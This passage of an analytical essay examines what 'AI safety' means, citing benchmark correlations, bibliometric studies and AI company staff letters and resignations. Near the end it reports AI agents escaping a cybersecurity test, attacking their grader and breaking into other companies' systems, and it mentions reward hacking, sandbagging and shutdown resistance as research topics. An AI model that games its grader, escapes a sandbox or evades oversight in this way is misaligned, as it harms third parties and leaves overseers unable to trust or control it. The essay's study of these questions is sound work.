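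capability score of a model = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's result on one test, adjusted so that all the tests use the same scale, and each w is the weight of that test. The resulting number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. The team then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relationship, and −100 per cent means the reverse order. A higher safety score always means a safer result.

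| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its restrictions | −31.4% |
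| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so TruthfulQA was more like a capability test than many of the capability tests were.

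Meta used TruthfulQA as one of its three safety measures for Llama 2, and its results show that a company could have reported better "safety" simply by building a bigger model. Before any safety training, the four Llama 2 models scored 33, 42, 43 and 50 per cent on TruthfulQA, from smallest to largest. Larger models did not show the same improvement on the measure of hateful text. Two of the three did worse than the smallest model, and the other did about the same.

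Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They suggest three causes: people assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary work as safety to win grants. Hobbhahn had noticed something similar to the third among academics in Tübingen, who often preferred to relabel their existing topic.

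The content tests in the table, which covered bias and jailbreaks, correlated only weakly with capability, however. High correlations appeared in tests of alignment and scalable oversight, two subjects that people worried about catastrophe had promoted. QuALITY is in the table because researchers use its questions in experiments on how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

That result is weaker than it looks. An oversight experiment usually compares two ways of supervising the same model, so differences in capability between models need not affect its result. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon this precaution once a benchmark becomes popular. A property can also be valuable even if it correlates highly with capability. Users benefit if better models repeat fewer falsehoods, though that improvement would probably have come without a safety team.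 The strong negative result for biological weapons is almost guaranteed by the test's design, which counts knowledge against a model. The team did apply its criticism to its own work, since Hendrycks had led the creation of ETHICS.

### Should the word cover all of this?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. This very broad definition covers work on biased hiring software, invasions of privacy and human extinction. It may exclude research on whether a government can legitimately let an algorithm make decisions, because the main question there isn't about harm.

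They oppose definitions that limit the field to catastrophes from future systems or to the methods of safety engineering. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether an AI would have reasons to seek power, which is central to the older argument about catastrophe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best argument against the narrow definition is based on the work safety researchers do. Most run experiments on existing models, and an experiment on robustness or interpretability is the same whichever harm it might prevent. The harms can also share a cause, since a chatbot produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. If two teams publish the same experiment and only one adds a paragraph about superhuman AI, only that team has clearly done safety research under the narrow definition. They consider this gatekeeping, because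 the people who add the paragraph will mostly be those who already believe its argument.

They also expect the broad definition to prevent more harm, because funders would judge each project on its merits. Work on catastrophe could still get priority if it deserves it, though they suspect it often wouldn't. They want companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and they warn that a company could use talk of distant catastrophes to resist regulation of present harms.

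Someone who prefers the narrow definition can reply that funders are bad at this kind of comparison. A company can find out in a week whether new training has reduced the number of scam emails its chatbot writes, but it can't find out whether a study of deceptive AI has reduced the chance of a disaster in 2040. If both compete for one safety budget, the measurable project has an advantage whatever its merits. A separate name for work on catastrophe protects it as a ring-fenced budget would. Extinction also differs from other harms because nobody can learn from it and try again, as Microsoft could after Tay.

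The broad definition can also mislead the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings on AILuminate under normal use, though all the models did worse when testers used jailbreaks. These ratings cover only 12 kinds of text, but a reader could easily assume they cover more.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the better account of what existing safety research has in common. But their claim about reducing harm depends on funders being able to judge merit well, which they mostly assume. The narrow definition is also more useful for identifying researchers who fear catastrophe, because the broad one includes almost anyone who makes a chatbot more polite.

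### The catastrophic meaning in company frameworks and government institutes

The largest AI companies still addressed the older concern about catastrophe, usually in separate documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework between September 2023 and May 2024 that identifies abilities dangerous enough to require special precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's framework also covers models that might undermine human control. OpenAI and Anthropic were still judging new models against such thresholds in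 2026.

Content benchmarks such as AILuminate measure whether a chatbot complies with harmful requests, while the thresholds in these frameworks depend on what the model could do if it complied, or if it acted without a request. A very capable model that refuses harmful requests could therefore get a top grade on AILuminate and still cross a threshold for catastrophic risk.

The British government also separated the two meanings, by dropping the word "safety". It had set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study all the risks of AI, including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud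 and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to a government statement quoted in Fortune (2025). Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Critics feared that the government was abandoning people whom biased systems might harm. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The government dropped bias but not loss of control. In a written statement that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), it cited the international safety report led by Bengio and warned that risks may come "from the models themselves".

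The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. In both countries, officials kept much of the work on mass-casualty misuse but dropped the word "safety", which they may by then have associated with arguments about bias and censorship.

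### What a new recruit might never hear

A graduate who joins a chatbot company's safety team can now spend her first year writing requests for defamatory articles, checking whether the model refuses them, and reducing how often it refuses requests for harmless recipes. She can do the job well and care about the people it protects without ever needing the instrumental argument that Gates put to researchers in 2022.

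If she then says in a survey that safety deserves more priority, as most AI researchers do, she may be thinking of scam emails. So growth in the number of people with "safety" in their job titles is poor evidence that concern about catastrophe has spread. Her lack of worry is equally poor evidence against the engineering framing, because she never worked on any of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*.

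Some staff come close to the subject of catastrophe because the content taxonomies include mass-casualty weapons. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will help make nerve gas has to think about large numbers of deaths, but the danger she studies is a malicious person using an AI that follows instructions. She could take that danger very seriously and still think that an AI with harmful goals of its own is science fiction.

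This may change as companies sell agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. MLCommons kept its existing hazard taxonomy for a newer test of jailbreak resistance, but it also has a group developing tests of how reliably agents behave, according to its page *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The networking company Cisco goes further in *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which adds "Agentic Autonomy Failures" to the company's list of risks and warns that an agent can widen its own permissions, replace its goal or game the measure of its success. The last of these is reward hacking, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, so product staff who have never read that paper may now encounter it at work.

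## Do engineering safety and catastrophe research form one field or two?

Researchers who check chatbots for defamatory text, make image classifiers harder to fool, or study whether an AI would resist being switched off may all say they work on AI safety. Whether they belong to one field depends on whether they work on the same problems, write papers together or learn from the same people. Since 2025, three studies have counted papers and authors to map AI safety as a whole. None was designed to separate engineers from people who fear catastrophe, but some of their figures help answer the question.

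### What the peer-reviewed papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers to find out which dangers safety researchers work on. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large indexes of academic publications for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They found 2,783 papers and kept those that focused on AI, gave safety as a reason for the work and had lessons beyond one narrow application.

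They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as a classifier that goes wrong because someone mislabelled its training data. The next largest was about lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a network reaches its decisions. The smallest group included papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with work on whether an AI would let people correct it. Most often, researchers had developed and tested an algorithm.

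Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary safety engineering of aviation and medicine. They worry that defining the field by existential risk drives away people who doubt that risk but would gladly help make AI safer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a similarly broad view of the field on philosophical grounds.

The review shows that much published work addresses present problems, but its search made that result likely. Machine learning researchers call almost any method "robust" if it copes with messy data, whether or not they think of themselves as safety researchers. The search also left out most preprints, as well as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people who worry about catastrophe publish much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps.

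Someone who writes a paper on noise and outliers may still worry about catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose two papers to represent this group, one of which is Hendrycks and Gimpel's out-of-distribution baseline.

### 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers

In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published a larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, comparing AI safety with AI ethics, which deals with matters such as discrimination and accountability. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on the subject since 2018. They knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including MIRI, Redwood Research, Anthropic, Google Research and Meta. The collection runs to July 2025.

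One of them read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned each paper up to three labels from a detailed list of risks. Among ethics papers, the most common label by far was bias in automated decisions. Safety papers were most often about badly specified systems, a category that covers poor modelling choices, overfitting (learning the training data too closely) and unreliable benchmarks. Noise and outliers, the largest category in the 2025 review, came sixth of eight by number of labels. The categories had changed slightly, but most of the difference probably comes from adding the organisations' papers, so the apparent focus of safety research depends heavily on which papers are included.

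Safety and ethics researchers share several concerns, including interpretability, faulty benchmarks, weak governance, misuse and distributional shift, which was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. Safety researchers typically study whether a model still works when the data change, while ethics researchers study whether it is still fair. Their methods differ more than their concerns do. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system will affect, which safety researchers almost never do.

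Self-improving AI and systems that develop their own goals during training appear almost only in the safety papers, so ethics and safety research seem to overlap mostly on engineering problems. Overfitting is an exception, since it is an ordinary engineering problem that also appears almost only in the safety papers.

The two sets of abstracts have become more alike in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent change may come from AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose sound similar.

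### A rough count of catastrophe papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study also lists how often each of its 56 safety labels occurs. These counts are the closest available measure of how much safety research concerns catastrophe. The table shows a selection of them, and its right-hand column adds a rough judgement about each label that is not from the study.

| Label | Times used | Closest to |
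|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal modelling choices | 282 | Present systems |
| Robots and other machines in real use | 154 | Present systems |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | 140 | Present systems |
| Small changes to inputs that fool a model | 130 | Present systems |
| Wrongly specified goals or rewards | 145 | Either |
| Lack of interpretability | 132 | Either |
| Reward hacking | 97 | Either |
| Instrumental goals, such as gaining power | 120 | Catastrophe |
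| Self-improving AI | 37 | Catastrophe |
| Resistance to shutdown | 34 | Catastrophe |
| Pretending to share the developers' goals | 33 | Catastrophe |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | 21 | Catastrophe |
| Political destabilisation and coups | 20 | Catastrophe |
| Training that produces a system with its own goals | 14 | Catastrophe |
| Deliberately doing badly on tests | 13 | Catastrophe |

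The eight labels closest to catastrophe occur 292 times, about as often as "suboptimal modelling choices" alone. A paper can have several labels, so between 120 and 292 papers have at least one of these eight. If the counts cover only the safety papers, that is between 7 and 16 per cent of the 1,780. Adding cyberattacks and "accumulative systemic risks", which build up gradually across society, would raise the upper figure to 25 per cent.

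Two features of the collection distort these shares in opposite directions. Several of the 35 organisations exist because their founders feared a catastrophe, which raises the shares. Others publish a lot of ordinary machine learning, and some of it ended up in the safety collection, which lowers them. For example, *Consistency Models* (2023) presents a faster way to generate images and has a label for malicious deepfakes. Another paper is about teamwork in the card game Hanabi.

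Readers also can't tell from the labels why a researcher chose a topic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* described the overlap between existential safety and nearer problems as "a feature, not a bug", because it could lead to fruitful collaborations. But because of that overlap, nobody can use abstracts to count the researchers who worry about catastrophe.

### Who writes papers with whom

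Co-authorship is better evidence of a shared field than similar wording, since people have to know one another to write a paper together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the distance between safety and ethics. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that matched a keyword but were about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

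Each paper got a score:

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

Roytburg and Miller classified papers that scored 1 as pure safety, papers that scored 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. About 45 per cent of the papers were pure safety, 46 per cent pure ethics and 9 per cent mixed. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers together, and analysed the 4,564 who had written at least two.

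In this analysis, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, compared with about half if authors from two groups of these sizes had paired up at random. But 51 per cent of the authors were themselves mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two closed communities.

The explanation seems to lie in how the percentage works. Taken separately, safety authors had 73.5 per cent of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2 per cent with other ethics authors. All three figures fit together if, for every 100 links between the groups, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

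(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83%

This calculation must either leave out mixed authors or assign each one to a side. The 83 per cent therefore provides little information about the people who work on both subjects, who make up half of the network.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few well-connected people connect the two communities. The 1 per cent of authors with the most connections lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1 per cent still lay on 53 per cent of them. Most of the concentration would therefore exist without any divide, because a few prolific people have a great many co-authors.

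Another test measured the share of author pairs linked by a chain of five or fewer collaborations. Such chains linked 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random, so the two groups are somewhat separate. But they linked only 15 per cent of pairs within ethics, which means that, by this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

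### The missing comparison

Roytburg and Miller separate ethics from safety, but their safety category covers both engineering problems and catastrophe. Its keywords include "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution" and "jailbreaking" as well as "existential risk" and "shutdown problem". A paper on detecting unfamiliar images and a paper on whether an AI would allow itself to be switched off can both score 1. Collaborations between engineers and people who fear catastrophe therefore count as collaborations within safety, but the share of collaborations within safety could be just as high if the two groups never worked together.

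No published study seems to have measured how often safety researchers who fear catastrophe write papers with those who don't. The closest evidence is the citation map by Toner and Acharya, which put *Concrete Problems* in a cluster about AI risk and the future, apart from the thousands of robustness papers. That suggests two literatures, but researchers can work together without citing the same famous papers.

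A first attempt would be fairly easy because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their labelled collection of papers. Someone could find everyone who wrote about resistance to shutdown and check how often they also co-wrote papers with robustness researchers. This would sort people by topic, but someone would still have to ask them what they believe.

### A community with its own forums and funders

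Without such data, the best descriptions of the field's social structure come from close observers. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk.

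They studied four of its activities, which reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate the future of humanity. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. One community then shapes her choice of career, her reading and much of her social life, and its members also work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

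Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. FTX went bankrupt within the year and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong", so it evidently didn't depend on one donor.

Ahmed and colleagues closely studied forums and prizes, which is a good way to learn how a community recruits and keeps members but can't establish what share of safety researchers belong to it. They chose places where the community's members gather and deliberately excluded parallel groups, so they were unlikely to come across many robustness professors with no interest in extinction. Bergal's survey of career influences fits their account but has much the same weakness.

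### Looking where the light is

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most safety researchers now choose problems on which they can make progress over problems that might decide whether humanity survives. His essay, *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), compares them to the drunk in an old joke who drops his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

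He offers two explanations. One is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two newcomers. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even if it could have fooled every sensor people use to check. A simple version is the cleaning robot that covers its own camera. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate between AIs, gets some small results, and has his grant renewed. As this repeats across the field, the share of people working on tractable problems rises without anyone changing their mind about what matters.

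Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. A newcomer notices the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier before giving the hard part much thought. She justifies the choice afterwards, or never has to because her friends treat the easier work as useful. He blames recruitment through effective altruist student clubs. He thinks the clubs attract fairly typical science students, and that the hard problems need people about as skilled as a physicist with a doctorate.

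The essay contains very little evidence. Wentworth says he is taking the drift for granted and speculating about other people's thinking, and he refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He admits that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on, so his model can explain a drift without showing that it is a mistake. One later reviewer on the forum said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of participants in MATS, the safety training programme, and that much of what he criticises is sensible attention to problems people can solve. Another found the essay insightful.

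A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* proposed a simpler reason why researchers left the hard problems. MIRI had pioneered the theoretical approach that Wentworth favours, and in the commenter's view, when these leading experts more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that anything similar was hopeless.

The label counts only weakly support Wentworth's view. Papers on topics close to catastrophe are a minority of the safety collection, as he would expect, but the labels don't match his way of dividing the work. For example, researchers can test existing models for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and get publishable results within months, and he might well count some of that work as searching under the streetlight.

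### The same people, seen from two sides

Ahmed and colleagues describe a field united by a fear of extinction and Wentworth describes one busy with lesser problems, but they are largely writing about the same people. Wentworth's newcomers enter the field through effective altruist clubs and training programmes, much as the hypothetical student does. Such a person can fear extinction throughout her career and still spend it on experiments that an unworried engineer would happily run. The two accounts conflict only if researchers' fears determine their topics.

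Neither account covers the many academics who started working on robustness because of a supervisor or a benchmark and never joined any of these groups. They share problems and methods with the researchers who worry about catastrophe, and some have taken grants from the same funders. If the two sets of researchers are as socially separate as the citation map suggests, safety research is close to one field when grouped by problem but at least two when grouped by personal ties.

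Wentworth describes people who were already worried about catastrophe when they entered the field and then settled into engineering. Many people at a safety conference could therefore fear catastrophe even if the engineering framing had never converted anyone.

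## Have AI company staff acted on catastrophic concern?

A researcher risks nothing by telling a survey that she fears catastrophe. If she resigns over that fear or criticises her employer in public, she may lose pay, shares or future work. Those acts are therefore stronger evidence of her beliefs than a survey answer, but still poor evidence of when she formed them.

### Departures and letters in 2024

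In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike publicly complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. He soon joined Anthropic, so he gave up less by leaving than someone with fewer offers would have. He was also not a convert to the concern about catastrophe, since he knew the argument years before he worked at OpenAI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, his 2016 thesis, uses "AI safety" as an umbrella term for research on existential risk.

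In June 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* lists 11 signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. According to The Hill, they wanted AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". The dangers they listed ranged from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.

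Six of the 13 signed anonymously, presumably because they expected trouble if they used their names. Daniel Kokotajlo signed by name. When he left OpenAI, he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. His refusal is very strong evidence of sincere worry, but he had worked for AI Impacts before he joined OpenAI, so he too had met the argument early.

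That September, a larger group of more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked California's governor to sign SB 1047. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. OpenAI staff who signed were contradicting their employer, which had publicly opposed the bill. However, someone could support the bill out of fear of terrorists using AI, without considering whether AI might escape human control.

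### What the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

The largest public act by AI company staff came on 28 July 2026, when employees warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support work with other countries on the technical methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

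The AI company employees who signed the request asked for the means to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that they had asked for a slowdown itself. A signatory could think the current pace is not yet dangerous, as Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote in a comment.

The open letter had signatories at nearly a dozen companies, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The total passed 1,200 within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison later gave it as 1,324. The most detailed record is a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*,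 by the blogger thezvi, quotes Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed by that evening. Trask divided slightly later totals by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories in the saved copy | Estimated share of staff | Anonymous (approximate) | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | A quarter | Endorsed the letter; its chief executive signed |
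| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Just under a fifth | Supported the aim |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | A third | General statement about safe development |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | A fifth | Declined to comment |

About 4 per cent of staff across the first three companies signed (1,095 of 26,259). This figure is rough because LinkedIn headcounts include salespeople and recruiters, and the Google headcount seems to cover only part of the company, while its signatories could come from any part. According to thezvi, the organisers concentrated on senior staff, and far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed.

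A staff letter can attract a much larger share of employees. In November 2026, the organisers of a letter asking Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive claimed signatures from over 20 per cent of the workforce, according to Financial Express' *'Bring Jensen back'*. People may be more willing to sign a letter about their own boss than one about international governance, so the gap doesn't show that the other 96 per cent of AI company staff were unworried.

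Besides members of safety teams, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, people who train new models, a lawyer, a labour economist, recruiters and sales staff. Only about 30 of the 867 who gave their names listed a job title containing "safety" or "alignment". That undercounts the safety researchers, because many people gave no title or a vague one such as "member of technical staff". Neel Nanda, who works on safety full time, is listed as a "staff research scientist".

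### What the comments reveal

Seventy people added a public comment on the first day. By a rough count of akrolsmir's copy, between 11 and 20 of them referred to catastrophe, human survival or people losing control of AI. The range is wide because some phrases, such as "a very dark future", are ambiguous.

A few staff were blunt. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." A manager at Anthropic called the industry's project "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Others worried about the labour market, attacks on hospital computers or the concentration of power. One comment reads, in full, "Seat belts and speed limits save lives", which someone who didn't fear extinction could also have written.

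The commenters were volunteers, and those with the strongest views probably had the most to say. Even so, most commenters did not mention catastrophe. They may have left it out to sound moderate, as Samuel Bowman did in the abstract of his 2021 paper.

The letter's wording made such caution easy. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that a reader could take "address emerging risks" to mean today's misbehaving models when a signatory meant the end of humanity. In thezvi's opinion, the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and should be, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI had attracted both Nick Bostrom and Oren Etzioni in much the same way.

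### How much did signing cost?

Many signatories risked little by signing. Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause AI development, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with her boss. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

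An action can be better evidence that someone fears catastrophe if it requires a personal sacrifice. Suppose that 2,000 of a company's 10,000 staff fear catastrophe. A petition signed by the chief executive might attract 20 per cent of the worried staff and 5 per cent of the others. That is 400 people from each group, so only half of these signers fear catastrophe. Now suppose that 10 of the worried staff resign in protest, and one of the others resigns for a different reason. Ten of the 11 people who resigned fear catastrophe, so a resignation is much better evidence about the person, although it identifies only 10 of the 2,000.

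The shares in the table fit this account, since they were highest where the company had been most supportive. They also fit a selection effect, because people who worry about AI may prefer to work at Anthropic. Google, which did not endorse the letter, had the largest proportion of anonymous signatories. But about a quarter of the signatories at Anthropic also stayed anonymous, even though their chief executive had signed, so they must have had reasons for privacy other than fear of management.

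Signing became even less risky that autumn. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk joined him the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. After that, employees of their companies who supported pacing were repeating their employer's official position.

### Did the July incident produce the signatures?

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident frightened people inside the industry. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Some staff may therefore have signed the letter because of the incident.

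The comments support this explanation less than one might expect. Only one of the 70 mentions the break-in, although another signatory at OpenAI wrote elsewhere that recent events had shown the need for more work on alignment. Many more wrote about the speed of AI progress. Matthew Rahtz had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google and still found the recent pace "a shock". Nicholas Joseph, who leads the main stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were taking over more of his team's work every month. Hinton and Bengio had also attributed their alarm in 2023 to surprise at new systems.

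The incident also involved reward hacking, one of the five engineering problems that Amodei and colleagues had set out in 2016. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and some attacked the system that graded them. Anyone who had worked on reward hacking would have recognised it and might have taken the incident more seriously as a result, but none of the commenters mentioned the connection.

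### A resignation and three dismissals

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'*. NDTV reported the same month that he had left before his equity vested, so resigning probably cost him a lot of money. Coxon had also signed the July letter. He is clearly worried about extinction, but his statement about his colleagues is only his impression.

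Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important members of staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, which set the case apart from earlier resignations. They risked less than he did, but publicly agreeing that an employer may be racing towards catastrophe takes more nerve than signing a letter the employer has endorsed.

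In early October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. All three had signed the July letter. They said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do. OpenAI said it agreed with those recommendations.

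The dismissals are harder to interpret than Coxon's resignation, because the three did not choose to leave. If their account is right, staff could be dismissed for speaking to outsiders about safety, even at a company that had endorsed pacing. If OpenAI's account is right, the case is little evidence of what happens to staff who speak out. The three reported that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. If so, silence at OpenAI since October is weaker evidence that staff are unworried than silence before then.

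Some worried employees have since begun to organise. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and argues that top researchers have unusual power because they are hard to replace. It suggests organising first around the fear that AI will automate researchers' own jobs, since that might attract colleagues who don't worry about alignment. The engineering framing also gave people a reason to help that did not depend on fearing catastrophe. Membership of such a union, like attendance at a robustness conference, would therefore be a poor guide to how many people feared extinction.

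### How the signatories came to worry

These acts show that a sizeable group of AI company employees will say publicly that AI may advance too fast to control, and that a much smaller group will give something up over it. It is unclear whether engineering work led either group to this concern, and nobody asked the signatories what they had believed when they entered the field.

Well-known signatories whose histories are on record usually encountered the argument about catastrophe early. Examples include Amodei, Nanda, Krakovna, Carlsmith and Catherine Olsson, who had investigated most of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he believed AI could go "very well or very badly for humanity". These people may be unusual, since the researchers whose early views were recorded are the ones who worried early.

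Of the 11 academics who received those robustness grants, only Dawn Song is named on the first day's list. Most of the others worked at universities when they got their grants, and those who stayed there could not have signed. Song, by then a vice-president at Meta, comes closest to citing engineering work as a reason for signing. She wrote that her evaluations, CyberGym and ExploitGym, showed that AI agents could find and exploit real software flaws. (ExploitGym was the test that OpenAI's agents had escaped from.) But she had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction two years before her group released CyberGym, so these evaluations may have strengthened her concern but can't have started it. Her older robustness work might have started it, though she doesn't mention that work.
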